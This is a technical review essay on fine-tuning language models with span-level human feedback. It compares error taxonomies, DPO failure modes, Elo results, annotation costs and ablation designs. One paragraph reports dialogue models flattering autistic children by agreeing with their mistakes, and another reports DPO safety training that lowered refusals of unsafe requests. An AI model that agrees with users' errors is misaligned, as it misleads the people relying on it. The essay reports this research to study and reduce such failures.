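Pala and colleagues chose their two error types in advance and used them to train a checker. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) instead drew up a list of merits and faults from readers' comments. They used the feedback to train the model that had written the answers. The model rewrote the passages readers disliked, one at a time, then learned to prefer each new version to the one before it.

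### A list drawn from readers' comments

GPT-4.1 wrote five demanding questions for each document in a set of Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote two answers to each question, with the document provided. For example, the task in one question was to write a staff training program that balances "sass" with professionalism, based on a restaurant review. Such questions have no single correct answer, so a list of factual error types would miss much of what readers care about.

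In a pilot study, three annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked in 100 answers and explained each choice in a phrase or sentence. CH-Wang and colleagues grouped these comments by theme into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. They call these reasons attributes, and the table gives some of them.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Liked: usefulness | Answers the question directly; gives a quick summary |
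| Liked: source | Quotes or paraphrases the document |
| Liked: contribution | States a useful fact; flags an important caveat |
| Liked: craft and style | Is well organized; is engaging |
| Disliked: poor content | Is factually wrong; is off topic; adds nothing useful |
| Disliked: misleading sourcing | Credits the wrong source; misrepresents the source |
| Disliked: craft and style | Is too wordy; repeats itself; offers too many options at once |
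| Disliked: other | Lacks depth; is too one-sided; "I just disagree with it" |

Most of the negative attributes are error types, but the last one records a reader's opinion without identifying what is wrong. Several also overlap. A passage that repeats itself is usually too wordy and adds nothing useful, so an annotator could tick all three attributes.

Four new annotators then marked 277 answers, ticking attributes instead of writing comments. They marked 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones, and ticked an average of 3.8 attributes per span. The spans contain about 115,000 words in total and average about 79 words each, far longer than the spans in the translation data.

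The annotators also chose the better of the two answers to each question. Marking and ranking a pair of answers took 455 seconds, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for ranking alone. In QA-FEEDBACK, by contrast, error labels cost four times as much per answer as rankings. Annotators marked about ten spans and ticked forty boxes for only 36 extra seconds of work, so they must have done much of the marking while they read. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that ranking such long answers already requires people to work out what they like and dislike, so recording it adds little effort.

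### Whether the annotators disagreed

All four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately about which answer was better (Fleiss kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all on exact spans and attributes.

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this variation doesn't mean the annotators held opposing views. Nobody had asked them to mark every good or bad passage, so they may have skipped spans they would have accepted as reasonable if asked. They may also have meant the same thing but drawn slightly different boundaries or ticked different boxes. The researchers therefore treat it as information about the range of human preferences.

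Some of this is plausible, because two people will rarely choose exactly the same boundaries for a 79-word passage. The QA-FEEDBACK workers also disagreed about boundaries, but Wu and colleagues found good agreement when they compared whole sentences or sub-sentences. CH-Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Evidence from translation supports the idea that annotators skip errors they would accept if shown them. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, showed professional translators the errors that a colleague had marked and let them change anything. For Chinese to English, they kept 62% of the marks, deleted 25% and adjusted the rest. For English to German, they kept 67% and deleted 21%. They also marked new errors, more than half as many as the first translator had marked, so the first translator had missed a lot.

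People may accept a mark just because it is already there. Riley and colleagues added fake error marks to random words that no translator had marked, and the translators left 13% of the fake marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. Translators' deletions of marks that were not their own show real disagreement, since they deleted only about 10% of their own earlier marks.

The annotators' tastes may also have differed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected critical comments from real conversations with chatbots and had a model decide which ones should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model judged that only 48% should. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has a fair objection, but a model shouldn't learn from it to make every recipe vegan. Each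 edit in CH-Wang and colleagues' data follows one annotator's wishes, and no step filters out personal taste.

The low agreement could reflect skipped passages, different tastes or careless marking. A second round of annotation could have determined the cause. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels and then judged their own and their peers' explanations.

### One chain of edits and four kinds of training pair

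To turn the feedback into training data, CH-Wang and colleagues gave Llama its own answer, the document, and all of one annotator's marks and reasons. They told it to fix one disliked span per step and write out the whole answer each time, but allowed it to change nearby text to keep the answer coherent. If a step appeared to change too much, they discarded the whole chain of edits and generated a new one. This produced 277 chains with 1,303 steps in total.

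One answer analyses a disappointed review of a restaurant called Nacho Daddy. CH-Wang and colleagues show part of the original and the final version, which differ in four places. If each difference came from one disliked span, the chain would look like this:

| Version | Change from the version before | A reason that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| $a^0$ | Original answer | |
| $a^1$ | Removes an introductory sentence that promises a closer analysis | Too wordy |
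| $a^2$ | Says the reviewer values the quality of the nachos, no longer their "quality and variety" | Misrepresents the source |
| $a^3$ | Explains at length why an even spread of toppings matters | Lacks depth |
| $a^4$ | Rewords the sentence that leads into dining trends | Confusing |

The third edit adds detail, but much of it is general comment on nachos that tells us little about this reviewer. Nobody rated the individual steps, and CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a step may not improve the answer, since a half-edited version can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

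The annotations and the chain provide four kinds of training pair:

- **Ranked pair:** the annotator's preferred answer wins against the other original answer.
- **First edit:** $a^1$ wins against $a^0$.
- **Full rewrite:** $a^4$ wins against $a^0$.
- **Stepwise edits:** each version wins against the one before it, which gives four pairs in this example.

### Why DPO can fail on nearly identical pairs

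Edited pairs seem ideal for DPO because the winner and loser differ in little besides the correction. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, found some support for this idea. They divided the winner's advantage in reward-model score by how much the two answers differed overall. Models trained on data with a higher ratio tended to improve more (correlation 0.59). But even the most similar pairs in their datasets differed by more than 300 token edits on average. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on stepwise edits, training sometimes broke down completely.

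One possible cause is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer drops further. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

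The model represents every possible next token $z$ by a vector $W_z$, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Part of the push that DPO gives each token is proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

where $y_w$ is the winning token, $y_l$ is the losing one, and the brackets denote an inner product, which is larger the more two vectors point the same way. Suppose each vector were a single number, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". The winner minus the loser is $-1 - (-1.5) = 0.5$. Multiplying each word's number by 0.5 gives a push of +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also raises "No" directly, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

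The same problem can affect safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, but for more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

In longer edited pairs, text after the first change also affects the loss, even where it is the same in both answers. Text before the change is equally probable in both, so it cancels out. If "dogs" replaces "ponies" in the answer about the South Pole, DPO makes the same closing sentence about Scott more probable after "dogs" and less probable after "ponies". *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO can spread its updates over such irrelevant tokens, and that the overall gap between winner and loser can grow while some of the winner's correct tokens become less probable.

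In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of damage in models for conversations with autistic children. To stop the models from agreeing with children's mistakes, the researchers trained them on pairs of replies that differed by small edits. Ordinary DPO changed the probabilities of text that both replies shared, and this coincided with repetition and overlong replies. When the researchers gave the losing reply's edited tokens more weight and its shared tokens less, the share of replies that an expert judged free of such agreement rose from 80–88% to 89–93%. Ordinary DPO can still work on edited pairs, since here it did much better than fine-tuning alone.

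Razin and colleagues found that the similarity of the model's internal representations of two answers predicted likelihood displacement, but the number of edits between the answers did not. Discarding the pairs that this similarity measure flags can hurt performance, however. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), keeping only half the pairs lowered a DPO-trained model's two benchmark scores from 9.37 to 6.16 and from 16.77 to 11.93.

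Another option is to fine-tune on the edits instead of using preference training. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) fine-tunes a model on the corrected span, given the text before it, but leaves a comparison with DPO to future work. Fine-tuning on the whole edited answer is riskier because, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out, an edit may fix only some of an answer's faults. For example, $a^1$ above is better than $a^0$ but still has three passages the annotator disliked.

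CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data. DPO was best for ranked pairs. For every kind of edited pair, the best was APO-down, a loss that D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*:

$$\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the winner's and loser's log-ratios from the DPO formula, multiplied by $\beta$. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, the loser's more than the winner's. It suits data where the winners are worse than what the model normally writes.

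The choice of APO-down is surprising, because it did worst in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' own test on revised answers. APO-zero, which makes the winner more probable, did best. But GPT-4 Turbo had revised those answers, so the winners were usually better than the trained model's own. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama revise its own text, and they first fine-tuned it on the final rewrites. A half-edited version may well have been worse than the fine-tuned model's usual output.

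### What the Elo scores establish

CH-Wang and colleagues compared seven models on new questions and summarized the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. These scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring model.

Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 questions, and a GPT-4-based judge made 2,898 on 138 questions. The 95% intervals below are for each model's difference from the best model, which was trained on stepwise edits.

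| Training data | Elo, human | Difference from best | Elo, automatic | Difference from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Final rewrites, fine-tuning only | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Ranked pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edits | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
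| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | | 1629 | |

The human scores imply that the model trained on stepwise edits would beat the one trained on ranked pairs 73% of the time. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so it only just excludes an even split. The difference was much clearer with the automatic judge.

Both judges' intervals include zero, so they do not show that stepwise edits are better than full rewrites. There is also no evidence that the larger number of pairs helped, because the reduced set scored almost the same. The automatic judge rated first edits clearly worse than stepwise edits, but people did not.

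CH-Wang and colleagues also say that first edits outperform ranked pairs. First edits score 60 points higher with human judges and 59 points higher with the automatic judge, but we can't tell how certain this difference is, because the published intervals compare models only with the best one. The intervals also account only for the choice of test questions, not for how the score could change if the same model were trained again.

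### Other differences between edited and ranked pairs

The models trained on edited pairs differed from the ranked-pair model in more than their pairs. They were first fine-tuned on the final rewrites, while the ranked-pair model started from the original Llama. This fine-tuning did not raise the score by itself, but it may have made the later preference training more effective. The losses also differed. Choosing the best loss for each kind of pair gives every method a fair chance, but part of the gap could come from the APO-down loss.

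The number of ranked pairs is unclear too. CH-Wang and colleagues report 277 examples for every method except the full set of stepwise edits. But annotators judged answers two at a time, so 277 answers should give only about 139 rankings. If the ranked-pair model trained on half as many examples, that could also have lowered its score.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made a larger comparison, using the same 32,000 prompts for each kind of pair. GPT-4 Turbo either chose the better of two answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct (ranked pairs) or made small improvements to one (revised pairs). With the best loss for each, revised pairs raised accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, by up to 7.65 points, compared with 4.65 for ranked pairs. On a later version of the benchmark the gains were 5.95 and 5.35, and ranked pairs did better on AlpacaEval, where a model judges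 the answers. Training worked much less well when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning answers from scratch instead of revising. Revised pairs can therefore be useful because their two answers are similar, not only because a stronger model wrote the winners.

No person marked anything in that experiment, which raises the question of how much the annotators contributed to CH-Wang and colleagues' result. The team did not train a model on edits that Llama made without human feedback, and they leave replacing annotators with a language model to future work.

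### Whether annotators needed to tick reasons

CH-Wang and colleagues also leave open whether annotators needed to tick attributes, or could have just marked the spans and let Llama guess what was wrong. Nor do they show whether annotators needed to mark the liked spans, which Llama did not rewrite, or whether marking only the one or two passages they felt most strongly about would have been enough.

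The researchers suggest that one span per answer could be enough, because the reduced set of stepwise edits did well. But that set came from chains based on all of an annotator's marks and included later steps. First edits are closer to what a single mark would provide, and they scored 95 points lower with human judges.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much a reason helps a model revise an answer. They inserted errors into answers by OpenAI's o3, for example by swapping a name or deleting an essential detail. They then gave two models different amounts of feedback and asked them to improve the answers. The table shows how often the revision fixed the error.

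| Feedback | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 86% |
| Something is wrong | 60% | 90% |
| What the problem is | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of the Llama model, scored six points higher when given a description of the problem than when given only a statement that one existed. A ticked attribute might have helped Llama less, because a description can also reveal where the error is, and Llama already had that information from the marked span. But the inserted errors had definite corrections. If a reader dislikes a paragraph because it is too one-sided, the paragraph itself may give the model few clues, and the ticked attribute could matter more.

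## How the lists of error types compare

CH-Wang and colleagues gave their annotators 39 reasons to choose from, while PathFinder-PRM distinguishes two types of error. The lists in the other experiments fall between these two in length. Many of them name the same faults, but they differ in where an annotator can put a label, whether one passage can have several labels, and what counts as evidence. These rules affect what a model can learn from the labels.

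| List | Error types | Smallest unit marked | Several types per unit? | Who assigned the types | Reported agreement on types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-FEEDBACK (long answers) | 5 for spans, later merged into 2, plus incompleteness | Span with one piece of information | No | 15 crowd workers | 83–92% of units, after merging |
| MQM (translation) | 22 in 8 categories | Any span | No | Professional translators | 24% of errors matched in place and category |
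| HaluQuestQA (explanations) | 5 | Phrase | Not ruled out | Subject experts | None |
| FineSumFact (summaries) | 7, plus "other" | Sentence | No | Llama 3 70B | None |
| PathFinder-PRM (mathematics) | 2 | Solution step | Yes | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None |
| Disliked passages (general requests) | 19, plus "other" | Any span | Yes | Four annotators | Negligible |

The agreement figures measure different things, so they can't rank the lists.

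### Three lists applied to one answer

Suppose a user asks who built the Panama Canal and when it opened, and a model answers:

"The United States built the Panama Canal. Its engineers started work in 1904. The canal opened to ships in 1912. Panama hats actually come from Ecuador."

The canal opened in 1914, and the remark about hats is true but off topic. The answer also leaves out the French company that dug part of the canal in the 1880s. Suppose the source passages support everything in the answer except the date, and a reference answer mentions the French company.

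| Fault | QA-FEEDBACK | HaluQuestQA | Liked and disliked passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | Inconsistent fact | Factuality | Factually wrong |
| Panama hats | Irrelevant | Relevance | Off topic; adds nothing useful |
| French company | Major missing background, with the number of the passage sentence | Completeness, on the first sentence or the whole answer | Lacks depth, on the first sentence or the whole answer |

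Similar labels have different effects in training. Under Fine-Grained RLHF, if the reward models judge everything correctly, the first two sentences earn +0.8 each and the sentence with the false date earns −0.2. The sentence about hats earns +0.2 because it is true. The policy receives the completeness reward at the last token, which is in the sentence about hats. If the completeness score is −0.5, that sentence's total falls to +0.05, although the missing French company is unrelated to hats.

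Sachdeva and colleagues used their labels to compare human and GPT-4 answers, with a separate score for factuality, relevance and completeness:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{sentences with the error}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

The canal answer gets 0.75 for factuality and 0.75 for relevance. Its completeness score is 0.75 if the expert labels only the first sentence as incomplete, but 0 if the expert labels the whole answer and that label counts against all four sentences. In their training data, Sachdeva and colleagues copied whole-answer labels to every sentence of the answer, so their feedback model would learn that the sentence about hats needs more detail. It would learn nothing about the false date or the digression, because it was trained only on completeness labels.

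CH-Wang and colleagues' method gives no score. Three disliked spans lead to three edits and three training pairs, so adding the French company, correcting the date and removing the hats each count once. Annotators could also tick reasons for disliking a response as a whole, but the prompt for Llama's edits included only the reasons attached to spans. If the annotator recorded the omission of the French company only as a reason for disliking the whole response, the final version would still omit it.

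Another reader might even like the remark about hats, since "engaging" is one of the positive attributes. CH-Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark text as both liked and disliked if, for example, they liked its content but not its style.

### Errors with no place in the text

Omissions are hard to handle for any method that penalizes marked words. Under the MQM guidelines that Fernandes and colleagues reproduce, a translator can record an omission precisely by highlighting it in the source text. But Training with Annotations applies its loss to the tokens of the translation, so it can't penalize an error marked in the source. If the translation had no other errors, training would make every word of it more probable, even though it is incomplete.

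Zhang and colleagues do not say how they handled omissions. Their DPO baseline compared the total penalties of two translations, so it could account for them. For omissions, judging the whole text may be more useful than marking a span.

Another solution is to list what the text should contain. *UniSumEval* (2024), a dataset of labelled summaries, defines completeness as the share of key facts that a reader can infer from the summary. Suppose the key facts about the canal are that a French company began it, that the United States finished it, and that it opened in 1914. The answer above supplies only one of these. This measure gives partial credit and shows what is missing, but someone has to write the key facts for every text. It also counts the false date twice, as a factual error and as a missing fact.

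FineSumFact and PathFinder-PRM have no type for omissions. A summary that leaves out the main event can therefore pass FineSumFact's checks without an error.

### The evidence behind a label

An annotator can spot a spelling mistake or a repetition by reading the text alone, but spotting a mistranslation requires the source text, and spotting a consistency error in mathematics requires the question and the earlier steps. The input a reward model needs therefore depends on the error type, and "factual error" has different meanings in different lists.

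If the passages did not say when work on the canal began, the year 1904 would be a factual error in QA-FEEDBACK and an "out of context" error in FineSumFact. An expert working on HaluQuestQA would accept the year because it is true. Training on the QA-FEEDBACK label teaches a policy to keep to the passages, while training on the HaluQuestQA label would also let it use facts from outside them.

The best unit of text to judge may also differ by error type. In HaluQuestQA, 42% of the experts' marks for factual errors were shorter than a sentence and only 13% covered several sentences. For irrelevance, 25% were shorter than a sentence and 36% covered several. Wu and colleagues did the opposite in training, judging facts by sentence and irrelevance by sub-sentence. Based on the experts' marks, a smaller unit for facts may be worth testing, although the forum answers in HaluQuestQA may contain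 longer digressions than the short answers in QA-FEEDBACK.

### Exclusive and overlapping types

QA-FEEDBACK and MQM both allow one label per stretch of text. QA-FEEDBACK gives irrelevance priority over factual errors, while MQM keeps the most severe error and breaks ties by the order of its categories. These rules save work and prevent double counting. If a mistranslated word is also ungrammatical, MQM subtracts 5 points for the major error and nothing for the minor one.

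Under QA-FEEDBACK's one-label rule, the label on a digression doesn't show whether it is also false. Each reward model in Fine-Grained RLHF scores every sentence or sub-sentence separately, so a policy can receive two penalties for a sentence that would have only one label in the training data.

Pala and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about each type separately, which is easy with two types. With 19, several labels can apply to the same fault, so a developer who added up the ticks would penalize a wordy repetition several times. CH-Wang and colleagues avoid this by treating all the ticks on a span as reasons for a single edit.

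Overlapping labels seem safer when annotators have time for them, because a developer can apply an order of precedence later but can't recover a label that annotators were told to leave out.

MQM translators choose an error's severity independently of its type, so a wrong date can be minor in one text and major in another. Fine-Grained RLHF has no severity grades for false statements, so it subtracts the same 0.5 whether the answer dates the canal's opening to 1912 or 1812.

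### Long lists and consistent labels

A long list describes errors more exactly. MQM, for example, has separate types for wrongly formatted addresses, dates and telephone numbers. But splitting a type can never raise raw agreement. If one worker calls a clause irrelevant and another calls it repetitive, they disagree under QA-FEEDBACK's five categories but agree once Wu and colleagues merge those categories. The 83% agreement on irrelevance is therefore an upper limit for agreement on the original categories.

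Agreement also depends on things other than the length of the list. Oh and colleagues list the agreement in earlier collections of labelled summaries, without specifying whether each figure covers the types or just the judgement that a sentence is wrong. With six types, two students reached an average kappa of 0.49. With eight, two linguists reached 0.42 on interviews and 0.34 on meetings. The lowest figures came from the shortest list, which had four types; two lawyers reached 0.17 on legislation and two doctors reached 0.11 on medical papers.

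Those figures may be low because errors were rare. Of the legal and medical sentences on which both annotators agreed, only about 5% had an error. If each annotator flags 5% of sentences, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so agreeing on 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Wu and colleagues' workers also agreed on 92% of sentences about facts, but errors were much more common there.

Language models also have trouble telling detailed error types apart. *FineSurE* (2024), the method that Oh and colleagues used to label their summaries, reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4% when deciding whether a sentence was wrong, but it often named the wrong type. Oh and colleagues' trained checker had the same weakness. A developer who wants a separate reward for each error type may do better with a few types that a model can recognize.

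### A general list or one for each task

Wu and colleagues name the choice of error types as a limitation of their method. Other tasks may need different error types and units of text, and working these out takes "non-trivial manual effort". CH-Wang and colleagues expect that tutoring, therapy or programming "would require developing new taxonomies". They also doubt that marking spans of text would suit code.

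Sachdeva and colleagues encourage others to apply their findings to summaries and translations. But they warn that even within question answering, questions from education or business may have other problems and need a different evaluation.

Broad labels can also be too vague to apply. *UniSumEval* rejects "coherence" and "relevance" for detailed labelling because their definitions are ambiguous. It instead checks whether each sentence of a summary matches a key fact, which is easier to judge but requires a source text.

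Separate lists make collections of labels harder to combine, though. Oh and colleagues combined 6,546 human-labelled summaries from four collections, but the lists of error types did not match, so they reduced every label to "error" or "no error". The checker they trained on these labels therefore could not learn to name the type of an error. A shared list would have let them keep the types.

There is some basis for a shared list of error types. QA-FEEDBACK, HaluQuestQA and the attributes used by CH-Wang and colleagues all include false statements, irrelevant text and missing information. MQM's mistranslation, addition and omission are close counterparts. Developers could use these broad types to combine datasets and compare models, and add narrower types for each task. They would still have to define the evidence and the unit of text each time, because the same name, such as "factual error",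 can be applied under different rules.

Some training methods depend much less on the list of error types. Zhang and colleagues argue that Training with Annotations could use marked spans from many tasks, which is plausible because its loss needs a location and a weight but no type. Fine-Grained RLHF can also work with any set of types, but it needs a new reward model for each type. It may also need new reward models when the policy changes, even if the list stays the same. Wu and colleagues did not use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers, because the models were trained on the output of T5-large and might not score ChatGPT's answers reliably.

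## Testing which part of the feedback helps

Several methods that use error labels have produced better models than training on preference rankings. The error types may not be the reason, because these methods usually differ from their baselines in several ways at once. Fine-Grained RLHF, for example, differs from ordinary RLHF in at least six ways.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Fine-Grained RLHF |
|---|---|---|
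| Location of errors | Not given | By sentence or sub-sentence |
| Error types | None | Three |
| Rewards | One at the end of the answer | One after each unit |
| Reward models | One | Three |
| Workers' corrections | Not used | Used for the completeness reward |
| Training data for the reward models | Up to 17,118 pairs | 20,449 verdicts and 6,821 pairs |

Any of these differences could have improved the answers. In the toxicity experiment, for example, more frequent rewards helped even though there was only one type of error.

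### What each experiment varied

In the table below, "isolated" means at least one comparison changed the component and little else. "Bundled" means training used the component but no comparison varied it alone. "Ignored" means the labels included the component but training made little or no use of it. A dash means the labels did not include the component.

| Experiment | Model trained | Location | Type | Severity | Explanation | Correction |
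|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Grained RLHF | Writer | Isolated, for toxicity only | Bundled | Ignored | – | Bundled |
| Training with Annotations | Writer | Isolated | Ignored | Bundled | – | – |
| Token rewards from xCOMET | Writer | Isolated | – | Bundled | – | – |
| Error-Informed Refinement | Feedback model | Bundled | Ignored | – | Bundled | – |
| FineSumFact | Checker | Bundled | Isolated | – | Isolated | – |
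| PathFinder-PRM | Checker | Bundled | Isolated | – | – | – |
| Stepwise edits | Writer | Bundled | Bundled | – | Bundled | Bundled |

Only FineSumFact and PathFinder-PRM isolated the effect of naming the error type, and both trained a checker. None of the seven experiments trained a writing model on the same marked spans with and without the error types, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

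### Matching the budgets

A fair comparison gives both kinds of feedback the same budget, but the result can depend on how the researchers measure that budget. Oh and colleagues trained one checker on human verdicts and others on different numbers of labels from Llama 3 70B.

| Source of labels | Summaries | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 12,830 | 68.6% |
| People | 5,853 | 69.8% |
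| Llama 3 70B | 25,660 | 71.6% |

The model's labels did slightly worse than the human labels, even though they covered more than twice as many summaries. Human labels would probably do better on the same number of summaries, but the model's labels are so much cheaper that they would probably do better on the same budget. The differences in accuracy are small enough that chance could have affected the ranking of the three checkers, but both correlations with human judgments give the same ranking.

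A similar calculation is possible with the experiment on liked and disliked passages. Ranking a pair of answers took 419 seconds, and marking the pair added 9% to that time.

| What both methods have in common | Rankings alone | Rankings and marked spans |
|---|---|---|
| 277 answers | 139 ranked pairs, 16 hours | 1,303 edited pairs, 18 hours |
| 18 hours of work | 151 ranked pairs | 1,303 edited pairs |
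| 1,303 training pairs | 152 hours | 18 hours |

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure is more than nine times as fast per training pair, but they warn against simply counting pairs. Their results support the warning, since training on 277 of the edited pairs worked almost as well as training on all 1,303. Several edits of one answer probably help training less than the same number of edits of different answers.

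The benefit of the extra 9% of annotation time should be measured as a rise in Elo from 1465, the score of the model trained on rankings, to 1634. The paper also measures it from 1612, but the model with that score learned from full rewrites, which required the same marked spans.

Fine-grained feedback can also work less well than a single overall rating. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in reward models for generated images, using about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the objects in the prompt, and then combined them into a rating. AI models supplied the attribute labels.

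The direct model predicted ratings of new images better, both for the same number of images and for the same estimated cost. When people compared images chosen by the two kinds of model, they preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of cases and the attribute model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest.

Collins and colleagues then replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule based on three attributes: whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, a reward model that learned those three attributes did better than the direct model. Adding more attributes helped little, and using only irrelevant ones made the predictions much worse. Fine-grained labels helped when they covered the attributes that determined the rating, but a developer usually can't know those attributes in advance.

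The cost estimate was based on the assumption that every judgment costs the same, so judging three attributes would cost three times as much as making one overall judgment. But Collins and colleagues found that people comparing images took 52.7 seconds to make an overall judgment and 59.7 seconds to judge all three of those attributes, only 13% longer.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by recording how long annotators spend on each component. They can then train on several amounts of data and plot the results against hours of annotation. If one method gives the best results at every number of hours, the choice of hours doesn't affect which method comes out ahead.

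### Methods that ignore part of a label

A component of the feedback can't improve a model if the training method doesn't use it. Training with Annotations turns each translator's marks into one weight per token and then treats neighbouring tokens with the same weight as a single span, so a minor mistranslation directly followed by a minor grammatical error counts as one error.

Deleting the error types would therefore change only the weight of minor punctuation errors. A test with this method would show almost no benefit from the types, but we couldn't generalize that result to other methods.

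A simple check is to change the types of a few errors before training and see whether the loss changes. If it doesn't, the researchers need another method or a modified loss. Zhang and colleagues could give each combination of severity $s$ and type $c$ its own weight:

$$-w_{s,c}\log(1-p_{\text{span}})$$

The version with error types would then have more weights to tune. If someone tries 20 settings for that version and one for the other, the version with types may score higher just by luck, so both should get the same number of attempts.

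Using written explanations requires a method that takes text as input, such as CH-Wang and colleagues' rewriting prompt. A prompt like this can include all five components, so it suits a test that removes them one at a time.

### Choosing an independent judge

A model trained to avoid certain errors has an advantage if the judges look for the same errors, as they did in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

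Choosing which version of a model to keep can introduce the same problem. Zhang and colleagues checked their models every 500 steps and kept the version with the best average of MetricX and sign-reversed COMET. MetricX varies over a much wider range than COMET, so it largely determined which version they kept. In English-to-German translation, for example, plain fine-tuning and Training with Annotations differed by 0.63 in their final MetricX scores but by only 0.026 in COMET. MetricX was also trained on the same error labels as the translation models. All the methods went through this selection, so it didn't necessarily favour Training with Annotations.

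An unrelated judge can still judge poorly. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) fine-tuned three models on chatbot replies that had received positive feedback from users. A person and three automatic judges then compared each model's answers from before and after fine-tuning. The table shows how often they preferred the fine-tuned model.

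| Judge | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 69% | 81.5% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 74% | 78% |
| FsfairX reward model | 48% | 60% | 72% |
| Eurus reward model | 31% | 38% | 70% |

For the two smaller models, Eurus's results were the opposite of the person's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the reward models were trained only on the output of stronger models.

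The safest main measure is a comparison by people who have never seen the list of error types. They should see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, and decide only which is better. Researchers can add an automatic judge after checking that it agrees with people on the same kind of text, and they can count errors by type as a secondary measure.

### How many answers to judge

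Fine-Grained RLHF's overall lead over ordinary RLHF, 30.5% to 24.5% with the rest ties, could easily have been chance. To find how many comparisons it takes to detect such a difference reliably, count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The average is

$$d = 0.305 - 0.245 = 0.06$$

and the variance is

$$0.305 + 0.245 - 0.06^2 = 0.5464$$

With $n$ comparisons, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{0.5464/n}$. A test at the usual 5% level requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting one, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that:

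$$0.06 = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.5464}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.5464}{0.06^2} \approx 1{,}190$$

Wu and colleagues made 200 comparisons, which gave them only about a 21% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. They would have needed about 1,200 for an 80% chance. With 200 comparisons and the same share of ties, the true difference would have to be about 14 points for an 80% chance.

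Error types may account for only part of the difference between two methods. If they contributed three of the six points, a test would need about 4,800 comparisons, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

CH-Wang and colleagues had even fewer comparisons for each pair of models. Their 263 human comparisons covered seven models, which form 21 pairs, so each pair had about 13 on average. Elo scores help by combining results across all the pairs, but the scores' intervals were still wide.

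The same model trained twice on the same data can turn out slightly better or worse by chance, and making more comparisons doesn't remove that difference. Wu and colleagues trained each system three times and drew the judged answers from all three runs, which makes it less likely that one lucky run decides the result.

### Deleting and shuffling labels

A workable experiment would collect full labels once and then make several altered copies. Every version would contain the same answers, marked by the same people. The researchers would train the same starting model on each version, using a method that can read every component:

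1. **Full labels.** Nothing changes.
2. **No types.** Each span is marked only as an error.
3. **Shuffled types.** The types are exchanged at random among the marked spans, so each type remains as common as before.
4. **No locations.** Each error applies to the whole answer. In a method that uses penalties, the penalty for four wrong words in a 40-word answer is spread over all 40.
5. **No explanations.** The written reasons are deleted.

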